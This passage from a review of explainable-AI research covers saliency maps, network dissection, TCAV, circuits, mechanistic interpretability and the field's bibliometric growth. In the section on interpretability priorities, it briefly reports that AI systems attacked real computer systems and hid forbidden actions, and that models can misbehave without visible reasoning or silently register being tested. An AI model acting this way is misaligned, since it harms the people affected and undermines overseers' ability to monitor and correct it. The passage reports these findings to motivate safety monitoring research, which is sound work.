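Researchers have also applied the idea to sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that people can interpret each one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that features from a language model with random weights can have interpretability scores surprisingly close to those of features from a trained model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder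 instead. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at changing the model's behaviour (0.73 compared with 0.72). On artificial data with known features, three of the four designs tested found only 7–9% of those features. A feature, like an edge in a heat map, can evidently look meaningful without reflecting anything the model learned.

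*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) checked SHAP scores for 116 such features by altering each feature and measuring the effect. A feature's SHAP importance correlated only weakly with the size of its effect, at 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. SHAP did not reliably predict whether the effect would be positive or negative, but the linear classifier's weights predicted this fairly well (0.41).

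There is still no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares three criteria: how well an explanation's scores predict changes in the output, whether the top features are enough to preserve the prediction, and how far the output falls without them. These criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* adds that when a test deletes parts of an image, the result also depends on the size of the parts and what replaces them. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) attributes some of the trouble to a lack of agreement about what the maps are for. "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" need different maps, but most measures only cover the first question.

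*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two checkable conditions for a faithful explanation. The explanation's scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how changing the input affects the model's output, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. The second condition addresses the problem that altered inputs, such as images with blurred patches or impossible loan applicants, have posed for these methods since 2008. It also means that a bank may not be able to get a faithful explanation of a finished network without retraining it.

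## Concepts and circuits inside networks, 2017–2020

Even a faithful heat map that highlights a zebra doesn't show whether the network responded to the stripes, the outline or the legs. From 2017, several groups studied what networks represent in their intermediate layers. Some searched the network for concepts that people already use, such as stripes, while others examined the network's own parts and tried to work out what each one did.

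### Network dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) matched the units of image networks to labelled concepts. A unit here is one filter of a convolutional layer, whose activations form a grid over the image. The researchers combined several existing collections of pictures into a dataset called Broden, with labels for more than 1,000 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. The procedure for each unit was:

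1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activations.
2. Find the level that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of its image and mark the areas above that level.
4. Compare the marked areas with the labelled areas for each concept, across the whole dataset.

The score is the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled, divided by the number that are marked, labelled or both. Suppose a unit's marked areas cover 1,000 pixels, the lamps in the dataset cover 1,500, and 500 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 2,000 pixels, so the unit scores 0.25 for "lamp". Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if it scored above 0.04, and named it after its highest-scoring concept. This threshold is low, but changing it did not change the ranking of the networks.

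They also asked crowd workers whether the labels fitted the image patches that activated each unit most. For units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer they accepted only 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden had too few concepts for simple patterns. The method can find only concepts that are labelled in its dataset. It gave the label "chequered" to one unit that people had called a window detector.

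Bau and colleagues tested whether individual units are more meaningful than mixtures of units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer, which replaced each unit with a weighted mixture of all of them. The next layer can undo a rotation exactly, so the network's answers need not change, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Two networks can therefore give identical answers and differ greatly in how interpretable their units are. LIME cannot reveal this difference because it uses only the outputs.

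DARPA's XAI programme helped fund a longer version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). The results fit poorly with DARPA's chart of accuracy against explainability. ResNet, the deepest of the networks, had the most detectors, and AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate, had the fewest. But a training technique called batch normalisation slightly raised one network's accuracy and removed many of its detectors. Bau and colleagues concluded that researchers have to measure interpretability separately from accuracy.

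### Stripes and zebras

A label from network dissection describes what a unit responds to, but that feature may have little effect on the network's answer, as Zeiler and Fergus had found with the lettering on a car. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method that measures how a concept chosen by the user affects the answer.

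To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognizes zebras, the user collects some photographs of striped things and some random photographs. The computer runs both sets through the network, records the activations in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector, *v*, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. This direction does not have to match any single unit.

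The next step measures how the zebra score changes when the activations for a photograph *x* move slightly in that direction:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*,

where *f*(*x*) is the layer's activations and *h* is the zebra score as a function of them. Suppose a layer has only two units, the gradient of the score is (0.5, −0.2) and *v* is (0.8, 0.6). Then *S* is 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, so a little more "stripedness" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive. If *S* is positive for 90 photographs out of 100, the score is 0.9, however large or small the 90 effects are.

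A random set of photographs also produces a vector, which may get a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore typically repeated the training 500 times with different random photographs and discarded a concept if its average score did not differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras. "Striped" was the most important of the concepts that passed.

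TCAV also confirmed some suspicions about two widely used networks. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender. With only 30 pictures per concept, TCAV found that arms were important to the class "dumbbell", which agreed with an earlier generated image of a dumbbell with an arm attached.

To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture. In some versions the captions were often wrong. The researchers measured how much each network depended on the captions by testing its accuracy without them, and the TCAV scores closely followed this measure. When 50 crowd workers judged from heat maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, and were about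 as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is further evidence against heat maps, but the experiment did not show that people would use TCAV scores correctly, because the workers never saw any.

Kim and colleagues also examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted wanted the network to give the aneurysms less weight. TCAV had located the fault but didn't provide a way to correct it, whereas an expert could have corrected Caruana's pneumonia model by editing a graph.

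Unlike a heat map, a TCAV score is global, meaning that it covers a whole class, and it uses concepts the user chooses. But it can test only concepts that somebody has thought of. Nobody would have collected pictures of a copyright tag to explain a horse classifier before a heat map highlighted the tag.

### Feature visualization and its strange units

Chris Olah, then at Google, wanted to discover what networks represent without starting from a list of concepts. He started from activation maximization, a 2009 technique that generates an image to activate a unit as strongly as possible. On deep networks, this usually produces noise. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got much clearer images by slightly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image at each step of the search, so that only patterns that survived these changes could build up. They also changed the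 distance measure used in the search to discourage fine-grained noise.

An image generated to activate a unit can be clear but misleading. One such image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, but all showed fur. Photographs that activated the unit supported the idea that it detected fur, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur.

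For another unit, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars. The article concludes that single units are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks. An alternative was to study directions, which are weighted combinations of units like the stripes vector in TCAV, but the researchers wrote that they had "almost no clue" how to choose meaningful ones. The following year, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) released their visualisation software, Lucid, with notebooks that let anyone reproduce the pictures by clicking a button.

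### "Zoom In" and the curve detectors

By 2020 Olah was at OpenAI. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed to study networks as biologists study cells, by tracing individual units and weights, even if it took thousands of hours. They made three claims:

- **Features** are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in a layer, and people can understand them.
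- **Circuits** are groups of features with the weights that connect them. People can understand these too.
- **Universality** means that similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks.

"Feature" here means a pattern the network detects, such as a curve or a floppy ear, and no longer an input such as income. Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and modelled them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong.

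Their most detailed example was a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet. Each unit responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together the units cover all orientations. The first evidence was that images generated to activate these units contained curves, as did the photographs that activated them most. When the researchers rotated such a photograph, the unit gradually stopped responding and the next one in the family started.

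They then read the weights. A 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects each simpler curve detector in an earlier layer to each full detector. If the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid lie along a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. Suppose five positions on that curve each have a weight of 0.5. An image curve that passes through all five activates the simple detector at each point, and if each activation is 1, the full detector receives 2.5. A curve that bends the opposite way activates simple detectors with the opposite orientation, whose weights are negative, so it lowers the total. The full detector in effect responds to curves in which every short stretch points the right way.

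Finally, the researchers set all the weights by hand according to this account and obtained units that behaved much like the originals. *Zoom In* gives no figure for how closely they matched, but the test is demanding because someone who misunderstood the algorithm would be unlikely to rebuild it. Olah and colleagues also point out that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change. This kind of explanation describes the computation itself, as MYCIN's answers did, but people had written MYCIN's rules, while the researchers had to work out the circuit's rule from its weights.

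### Cars stored among dogs

In a later layer, one unit detects cars by combining windows at the top of its patch of the image with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car information over several units that mostly detect dogs, and no unit there detects cars as clearly.

Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and think it lets a network store more features than it has units. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, the overall pattern is enough for a later layer to distinguish them. Superposition would also explain "polysemantic" units, which respond to several unrelated things, like the unit for cats, foxes and cars.

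Superposition is a serious obstacle to reading circuits. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections. The researchers hoped to "unfold" such units into pure features or to train networks without them. Sparse autoencoders later became a popular way to attempt the unfolding.

The examples were also hand-picked, a worry that Olah's group partly shared. *Feature Visualization* had openly said that its pictures of random directions were hand-picked. *Zoom In* called its evidence for universality "anecdotal". That evidence was that two families of simple features, curve detectors and units that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse detail, had turned up in several networks. Even for the curve detectors, the researchers did not understand the role of many smaller weights. Network dissection, by contrast, had scored every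 unit in a layer, though only against a fixed list of concepts.

It was also unclear whether the approach could scale. After years of work, the group said it had "only scratched the surface" of one vision model. Olah and colleagues accepted that a statement about a circuit covers far less than a statement about the model's behaviour, but hoped that enough effort could connect the two. A verified account of a dozen weights would be useless to a refused loan applicant without the rest of the path to the decision.

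### How "mechanistic" became the name of a community

The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" came out of the series of articles that *Zoom In* began. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that Olah coined it to distinguish circuits from heat maps, which were losing credibility after tests such as those by Adebayo and colleagues. They find four meanings in use:

| Meaning | What counts as mechanistic |
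| --- | --- |
| Narrow technical | Work that finds the causal steps between a network's input and output |
| Broad technical | Any study of a model's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Work by members of the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models |

The cultural meanings arose after members of Olah's group moved to Anthropic and, in 2021, switched from studying images to studying language. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016, and had held a popular workshop on it since 2018. Most of the newcomers came from outside that field, and many from outside machine learning. Many of them feared that advanced AI could threaten human survival and hoped that understanding models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mainly shared results on blogs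 and forums such as LessWrong, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. As a result, many researchers in the older community did not know the new one existed.

When the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, the older community complained that the newcomers were rediscovering known methods. One example is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited it to a 2022 paper, but two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Another example is probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations, which is also how TCAV begins. The older community had already learned that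 badly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

Wiegreffe belonged to the older community and had co-written one of the papers in the dispute over attention, so *Mechanistic?* is not a neutral history. But its examples are specific, and Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making the field popular. They also call the study of circuits new and crucial within computer vision. Many researchers from the older community have since adopted the label "mechanistic", partly because students and funders look for it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a joint agenda by about 29 researchers who would once have belonged to separate camps. They include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as David Bau, who led network dissection, and Martin Wattenberg, who worked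 on TCAV.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found "significant" activity. The paper calls for researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives, much as Kim and colleagues tested their concepts against random photographs.

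### From full accounts to nearer results

*Zoom In* aimed to understand a network completely through its parts. That goal has since lost support at the companies that pursued it most. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific safety problems.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. This proved difficult, and the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss misbehaviour. Lindsey argues that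 this makes improving and using monitors that inspect a model's activations directly more urgent. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate activations into ordinary language. The researchers trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had registered that it was being tested in cases where its output did not mention this. The researchers checked this result with other methods. Such checks are necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does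 not directly reward descriptions that are faithful or readable.

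## How fast the field grew, and why

Research on explainable AI grew quickly after 2016, but published counts differ on how quickly. Nauta and colleagues found only 5 papers from 2014 and 3 from 2015 at the twelve computer science conferences they reviewed, then a steady rise with a marked jump in 2018. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had also found a jump that year in their survey. Adadi and Berrada had reported exponential growth in a 2018 survey, but Nauta and colleagues found exponential growth only at some conferences, such as ACL and ICML, not overall.

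Other researchers counted papers in large databases. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) used exact-phrase searches of Web of Science. *Multiplex coupling* (Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano, 2026) used a search of journal article titles in Scopus, and *A historical perspective of biomedical explainable AI research* (Malinverno, Barros and colleagues, 2023) used papers from PubMed, a free database of biomedical research. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) combined a keyword search with other researchers' reading lists and citations.

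| Source | What it counted | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nauta and colleagues | Papers at twelve conferences with words such as "explain" or "interpret" in the title | 361 from 2014 to 2020 |
| Jacovi | XAI papers in any field | 5,199 by the end of 2022 |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | "Explainable artificial intelligence" in Web of Science | 2 in 2017, 22 in 2018, 934 in 2022, 1,963 in 2024 |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | "Interpretable machine learning" in Web of Science | 4 in 2014, 960 in 2024 |
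| Aria and colleagues | English journal articles with "XAI" or "explainable AI" in the title | 3,629 from 2015 to 2025, none before 2017 |
| Malinverno and colleagues | Biomedical XAI papers in PubMed | 261 from January 2010 to February 2020, 1,017 from then to November 2022 |

The number of papers with the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" increased most steeply. It grew about 2.5-fold each year between 2018 and 2022, then rose by 36% in 2023 and 54% in 2024.

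### How much of the curve is a change of name

In Web of Science, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found one paper a year with the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" from 2004 to 2006, and apparently no more until 2017. In the ten years in between, researchers worked on rule extraction for credit scoring, Shapley values for single predictions, the first heat maps, the pneumonia model and LIME, but they used other names for this work. Part of the later growth therefore comes from wider use of the label. Counting titles is even less reliable, because the titles of the papers that introduced LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM contain neither "XAI" nor "explainable AI".

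Jacovi tried to reduce this problem with a list of 20 keywords, including "interpretability", "saliency" and "feature importance". A paper had to match at least two of them in its title and abstract. This method found 3,101 papers, and the rest came from reading lists and citations. But the list omits "comprehensibility" and "rule extraction", the terms that credit-scoring researchers used in 2007. Jacovi also warns that the collection favours computer science, influential papers and papers that call themselves XAI.

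The number of papers a search finds depends as much on where and how broadly it looks as on the search terms. Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers in Scopus when they searched titles and abstracts, about five times as many as Aria and colleagues found in the titles of English journal articles. A database can also miss most of a subject. Web of Science lists only 23 papers from 2024 with the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", partly because researchers in that field have published so much on blogs and forums.

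The disagreement about exponential growth probably also arises because the conference count mostly measures how fast researchers invented methods, while the biomedical count mostly measures how fast they used them. Of the 361 conference papers, 312 (86%) introduced a new method, which conferences reward. In biomedicine only 17% did, while half applied or evaluated existing methods. Inventing a method takes longer than running SHAP on a hospital's data.

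AI research was growing too, but in biomedicine XAI grew faster. Malinverno and colleagues found that XAI papers made up a steadily rising share of all biomedical AI papers. The conference counts are not adjusted for the growth of the conferences, which expanded greatly over the same years.

### Das and Rad's timeline

The survey by Das and Rad lists 29 methods from 2007 to 2020 and labels each as readable or post hoc:

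| Years | Methods | Readable models | Post-hoc methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007–2012 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2013–2015 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 2016–2020 | 19 | 1 | 18 |

The busiest year is 2017, with seven methods. The only readable model after 2015 is the neural additive model of 2020.

The list is selective and includes few early methods. Das and Rad set out to cover deep learning and searched for phrases such as "explainable machine learning" that few people used before 2016. They left out rule extraction from support vector machines, both Ljubljana methods, the gradients of Baehrens and colleagues, and the "intelligible models" of 2012. With these five added, and rule extraction counted as post hoc, three of the eight methods before 2013 would be readable, instead of two of three. The list also omits later models, such as CORELS and the Duke team's credit model, but with those two added, only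 three of the 21 methods since 2016 would be readable. So the share of readable models did fall, though from a lower starting point than the timeline shows.

The timeline lists algorithms, so it also leaves out research on people, such as Miller's review of how people explain things and the experiments by Lim, Dey and Avrahami. Some of its data-type labels are doubtful. It labels the data as text for a 2008 method that classifies brain scans, and as images for neural additive models, which Agarwal and colleagues tested on tables of patients and house prices. Such errors do not affect the split between readable and post-hoc methods, but they make the timeline a poor basis for counting methods by type of data.

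### Deep learning came first

Beaudouin and colleagues date the revival of explainability research to 2016 and give three reasons. Deep learning researchers needed tools to explain their networks, the GDPR made explanation a legal matter, and industrial companies needed explanations to get safety-critical systems certified. Other possible causes are defence funding, scandals over automated decisions, free software, new workshops, demand from medicine, and the COVID-19 pandemic.

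Deep learning is the most likely of these causes to have started the growth, because it was already influencing research before most of the others could have. Four of the seven methods on the timeline from 2013 to 2015 draw heat maps for image networks. These four came before the EU adopted the GDPR, DARPA announced its programme and ProPublica wrote about COMPAS. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, wanted to know why the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition worked so well.

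Unreadable networks were not new, however. In 1993 Gerald Peterson wrote that people would not use neural networks in critical applications unless they could trust them, and that trust required an understanding of their "inner workings". According to Beaudouin and colleagues, the difficulty of explaining networks contributed to the decline of machine learning research during the "AI winters", periods when interest in AI collapsed. As long as other methods worked about as well, people could avoid the problem by not using networks. After 2012, avoiding networks meant giving up a large gain in accuracy, at least for images.

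It is harder to say how much of the growth deep learning caused. Twenty-two of the 29 methods on the timeline are labelled "image", but Das and Rad were looking for work on deep learning, so that share may partly reflect their search. The other three methods from 2013 to 2015 were readable models. Two of them came from medical prediction, where the black-box alternatives included random forests and boosted trees, which are not deep learning.

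### The crowded year of 2016

In 2016, the EU adopted the GDPR, ProPublica published its article on COMPAS, DARPA issued its call for proposals, and LIME was published. A count of papers per year cannot separate the effects of these four events, and a researcher who started work on explanations in 2017 may have had all of them in mind.

Jacovi found that growth outside computer science was fastest in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The GDPR is a more plausible cause of the growth in 2018, when it began to apply, than in 2016, when the EU adopted it. The law passed in April 2016, when researchers had already begun many of that year's papers. There were also so few XAI papers outside computer science then that a handful more would look like rapid growth, and Jacovi suggests treating 2016 as an outlier in a related chart. However, the timing of the 2018 growth is just as consistent with the influence of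 DARPA, whose teams had started in May 2017, or of LIME and SHAP.

There is better evidence that technical researchers noticed the law. Goodman and Flaxman's article on the "right to explanation" is one of the four papers cited most often by XAI papers classed as mathematics. But a researcher can cite a law to justify work already under way. Comparing European papers with papers from countries without such a law would be a stronger test of the law's influence, but these counts don't include that comparison.

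DARPA's money came too late to explain any growth in 2016, and it funded only eleven technical teams. Each team would have had to write nearly 50 papers to account for even a tenth of Jacovi's collection. DARPA may have had more influence on the field's name, since the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" reappeared in Web of Science in the year its teams began work. If so, DARPA raised the paper counts partly by giving people a common label for work they would have done anyway.

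The evidence that scandals drove the growth is the weakest. COMPAS became a standard example, and XAI researchers in computer science often cite a reply to ProPublica's article. But much of the reaction went into research on fairness, which Nauta and colleagues left out of their count as a separate subject. A workshop on explainable AI took place in 2017, and another on the inner workings of language models began in 2018. New venues like these probably helped the field grow, but they were also a result of its growth, because people usually organise a workshop when enough researchers already work on the subject.

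There is stronger evidence for free software as a cause, at least of the later growth. Half of the biomedical papers applied or evaluated existing methods, and Malinverno and colleagues report that SHAP was frequently among them. The most cited paper in their collection, by Lundberg and colleagues, averaged more than 60 citations a month. Malinverno and colleagues also found that papers on explainability grew much faster than papers on causal analysis, which tries to establish what would happen if, for example, a doctor changed a treatment. They suggest this may be because explaining an existing model is convenient and causal analysis is difficult.

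Both kinds of research served the same hospitals and went through the same pandemic, so demand from medicine could hardly explain the difference between them, but ease of use could. By 2020 a researcher could also choose among several free packages that offered many methods through one interface. Das and Rad list four, including InterpretML, which offers LIME and SHAP alongside readable models such as explainable boosting machines. Ease of use does not explain how the growth began, since the first heat maps for deep networks appeared three years before LIME.

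### Medicine and the pandemic

Doctors wanted explanations long before 2016, as MYCIN's developers found when they surveyed physicians. Demand from medicine therefore cannot by itself explain when the field grew, but it may explain why so much of the growth was medical once accurate black-box models and free tools were available.

Malinverno and colleagues examined whether COVID-19 had accelerated the field's growth. They took March 2020 as the start of the pandemic and counted the papers published each month. Using a statistical test, they found a change in the trend in October 2020, and they estimate that it put the field about 25 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. They attribute the acceleration to researchers wanting to know how AI models worked after hundreds of AI tools for COVID-19 had disappointed doctors.

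They also read the abstracts to see what part the pandemic played in each paper:

| Role of COVID-19 | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Not mentioned in the title or abstract | 1,137 |
| Source of the data | 101 |
| Given as a reason for the research | 37 |

At most 14% of the papers published after the pandemic began mention it, so research on COVID-19 itself accounts for little of the rise. Malinverno and colleagues take this as support for their view that the pandemic accelerated the whole field. But one would expect the same figures if the pandemic had made little difference. Biomedical XAI was already growing exponentially, and with exponential growth the latest months always have far more papers than the earlier ones, which can look like a break in the trend even when the growth rate has not changed. The researchers acknowledge that they have not established a cause, which would require a comparison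 with many other research topics. They also mention DARPA's programme and a European Commission white paper on AI as other influences.

In Jacovi's figures, the 2021 growth spike remains when both computer science and medicine are excluded, so medical research on COVID-19 cannot fully explain it. Interest in explanations was growing across many fields that year. The pandemic may have affected those other fields too, but the spread of free software could also have contributed.

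### Who cites whom

As the field grew, a rising share of its papers had authors from two or more disciplines. According to Jacovi, XAI papers in computer science cite XAI papers in psychology and mathematics more often than the reverse. XAI papers in computer science and engineering cite each other about equally. XAI papers in the remaining fields, including medicine, overwhelmingly cite computer science papers, which rarely cite them back.

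The result for psychology is unreliable because Jacovi took each paper's field from a database that classifies papers automatically. Of the ten "psychology" papers that computer scientists cite most, at least two are technical studies of how to compute attributions for neural networks, so some of the apparent borrowing from psychology is computer scientists citing one another. If the result held, it would be encouraging, given Miller's complaint that XAI researchers ignored the social sciences.

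Explainable AI papers also drew on a narrow selection of work from other fields. Ten works receive 32% of their citations to philosophy, including Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 article on explanation by laws. "Accountable Algorithms" alone receives 44% of their citations to law. Judging from the percentages, they may have cited legal work as few as 54 times in total, even though they regularly gave the GDPR as a motive.

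Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, started from Jacovi's collection and added papers that cite it or that it cites, for a total of 20,604 papers and 306,668 citations. They used an algorithm to group the papers into research areas by who cites whom, without using the names of disciplines. Areas in statistics, psychology and computer science had connected the literature between 2000 and 2010, so Cunningham and Greene treated these as its foundations. They then checked how often large areas made up of recent papers cited these foundations. The links were limited, and areas in computer vision relied more on other recent work. Limited links don't necessarily show neglect, because researchers stop citing ideas that have become common knowledge, just as few people who use regression cite the statisticians who developed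 it.

Explainability methods spread into several applied fields. Aria and colleagues grouped XAI articles by the works they cite and, separately, by their keywords, then looked for groups of shared references that had spread into several topics. The literature around Grad-CAM had spread into research on brain tumours and plant diseases, and the literature on collections of decision trees into remote sensing and financial fraud. The largest group, 475 articles that rely on surveys and conceptual work about explanation, had only one link that remained when the researchers varied their settings, and it was to articles about explainability itself. A hospital team could apparently use heat maps without taking up the debate about what they explain. These findings are rough, since only 20 of the 50 links remained when the settings varied.

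Cunningham and Greene also looked for "knowledge silos", areas that exchange few citations with the rest. Two of the five most isolated areas were applications. One was the diagnosis of COVID-19 from medical images, with 296 papers, and the other was soil, water and nitrous oxide emissions, with 107. The measure may exaggerate the isolation of large areas, because it divides citations by the number of possible pairs of papers, and the COVID-19 area was one of the largest. But other reviews had found serious problems in both subjects. One concluded that none of the COVID-19 imaging models it examined was fit for clinical use, because of flaws in how researchers had applied machine learning. Another found that explanations of atmospheric models could conflict with what scientists know about the underlying processes, because the input features were strongly correlated. Specialists in Shapley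 values had been discussing the problem of correlated features since at least 2019.

Cunningham and Greene predicted how often two areas would cite each other from the similarity of their texts and of their links to other areas. They then looked for pairs that cited each other far less than predicted, to find gaps between areas that ought to have been in contact. Research on counterfactual explanations had some of the largest shortfalls, above all with computer vision, including work on brain tumour images. This may not all be due to ignorance, because Wachter and colleagues had doubted that their method would be reliable for photographs, which gave people who worked on brain scans a technical reason to look elsewhere.
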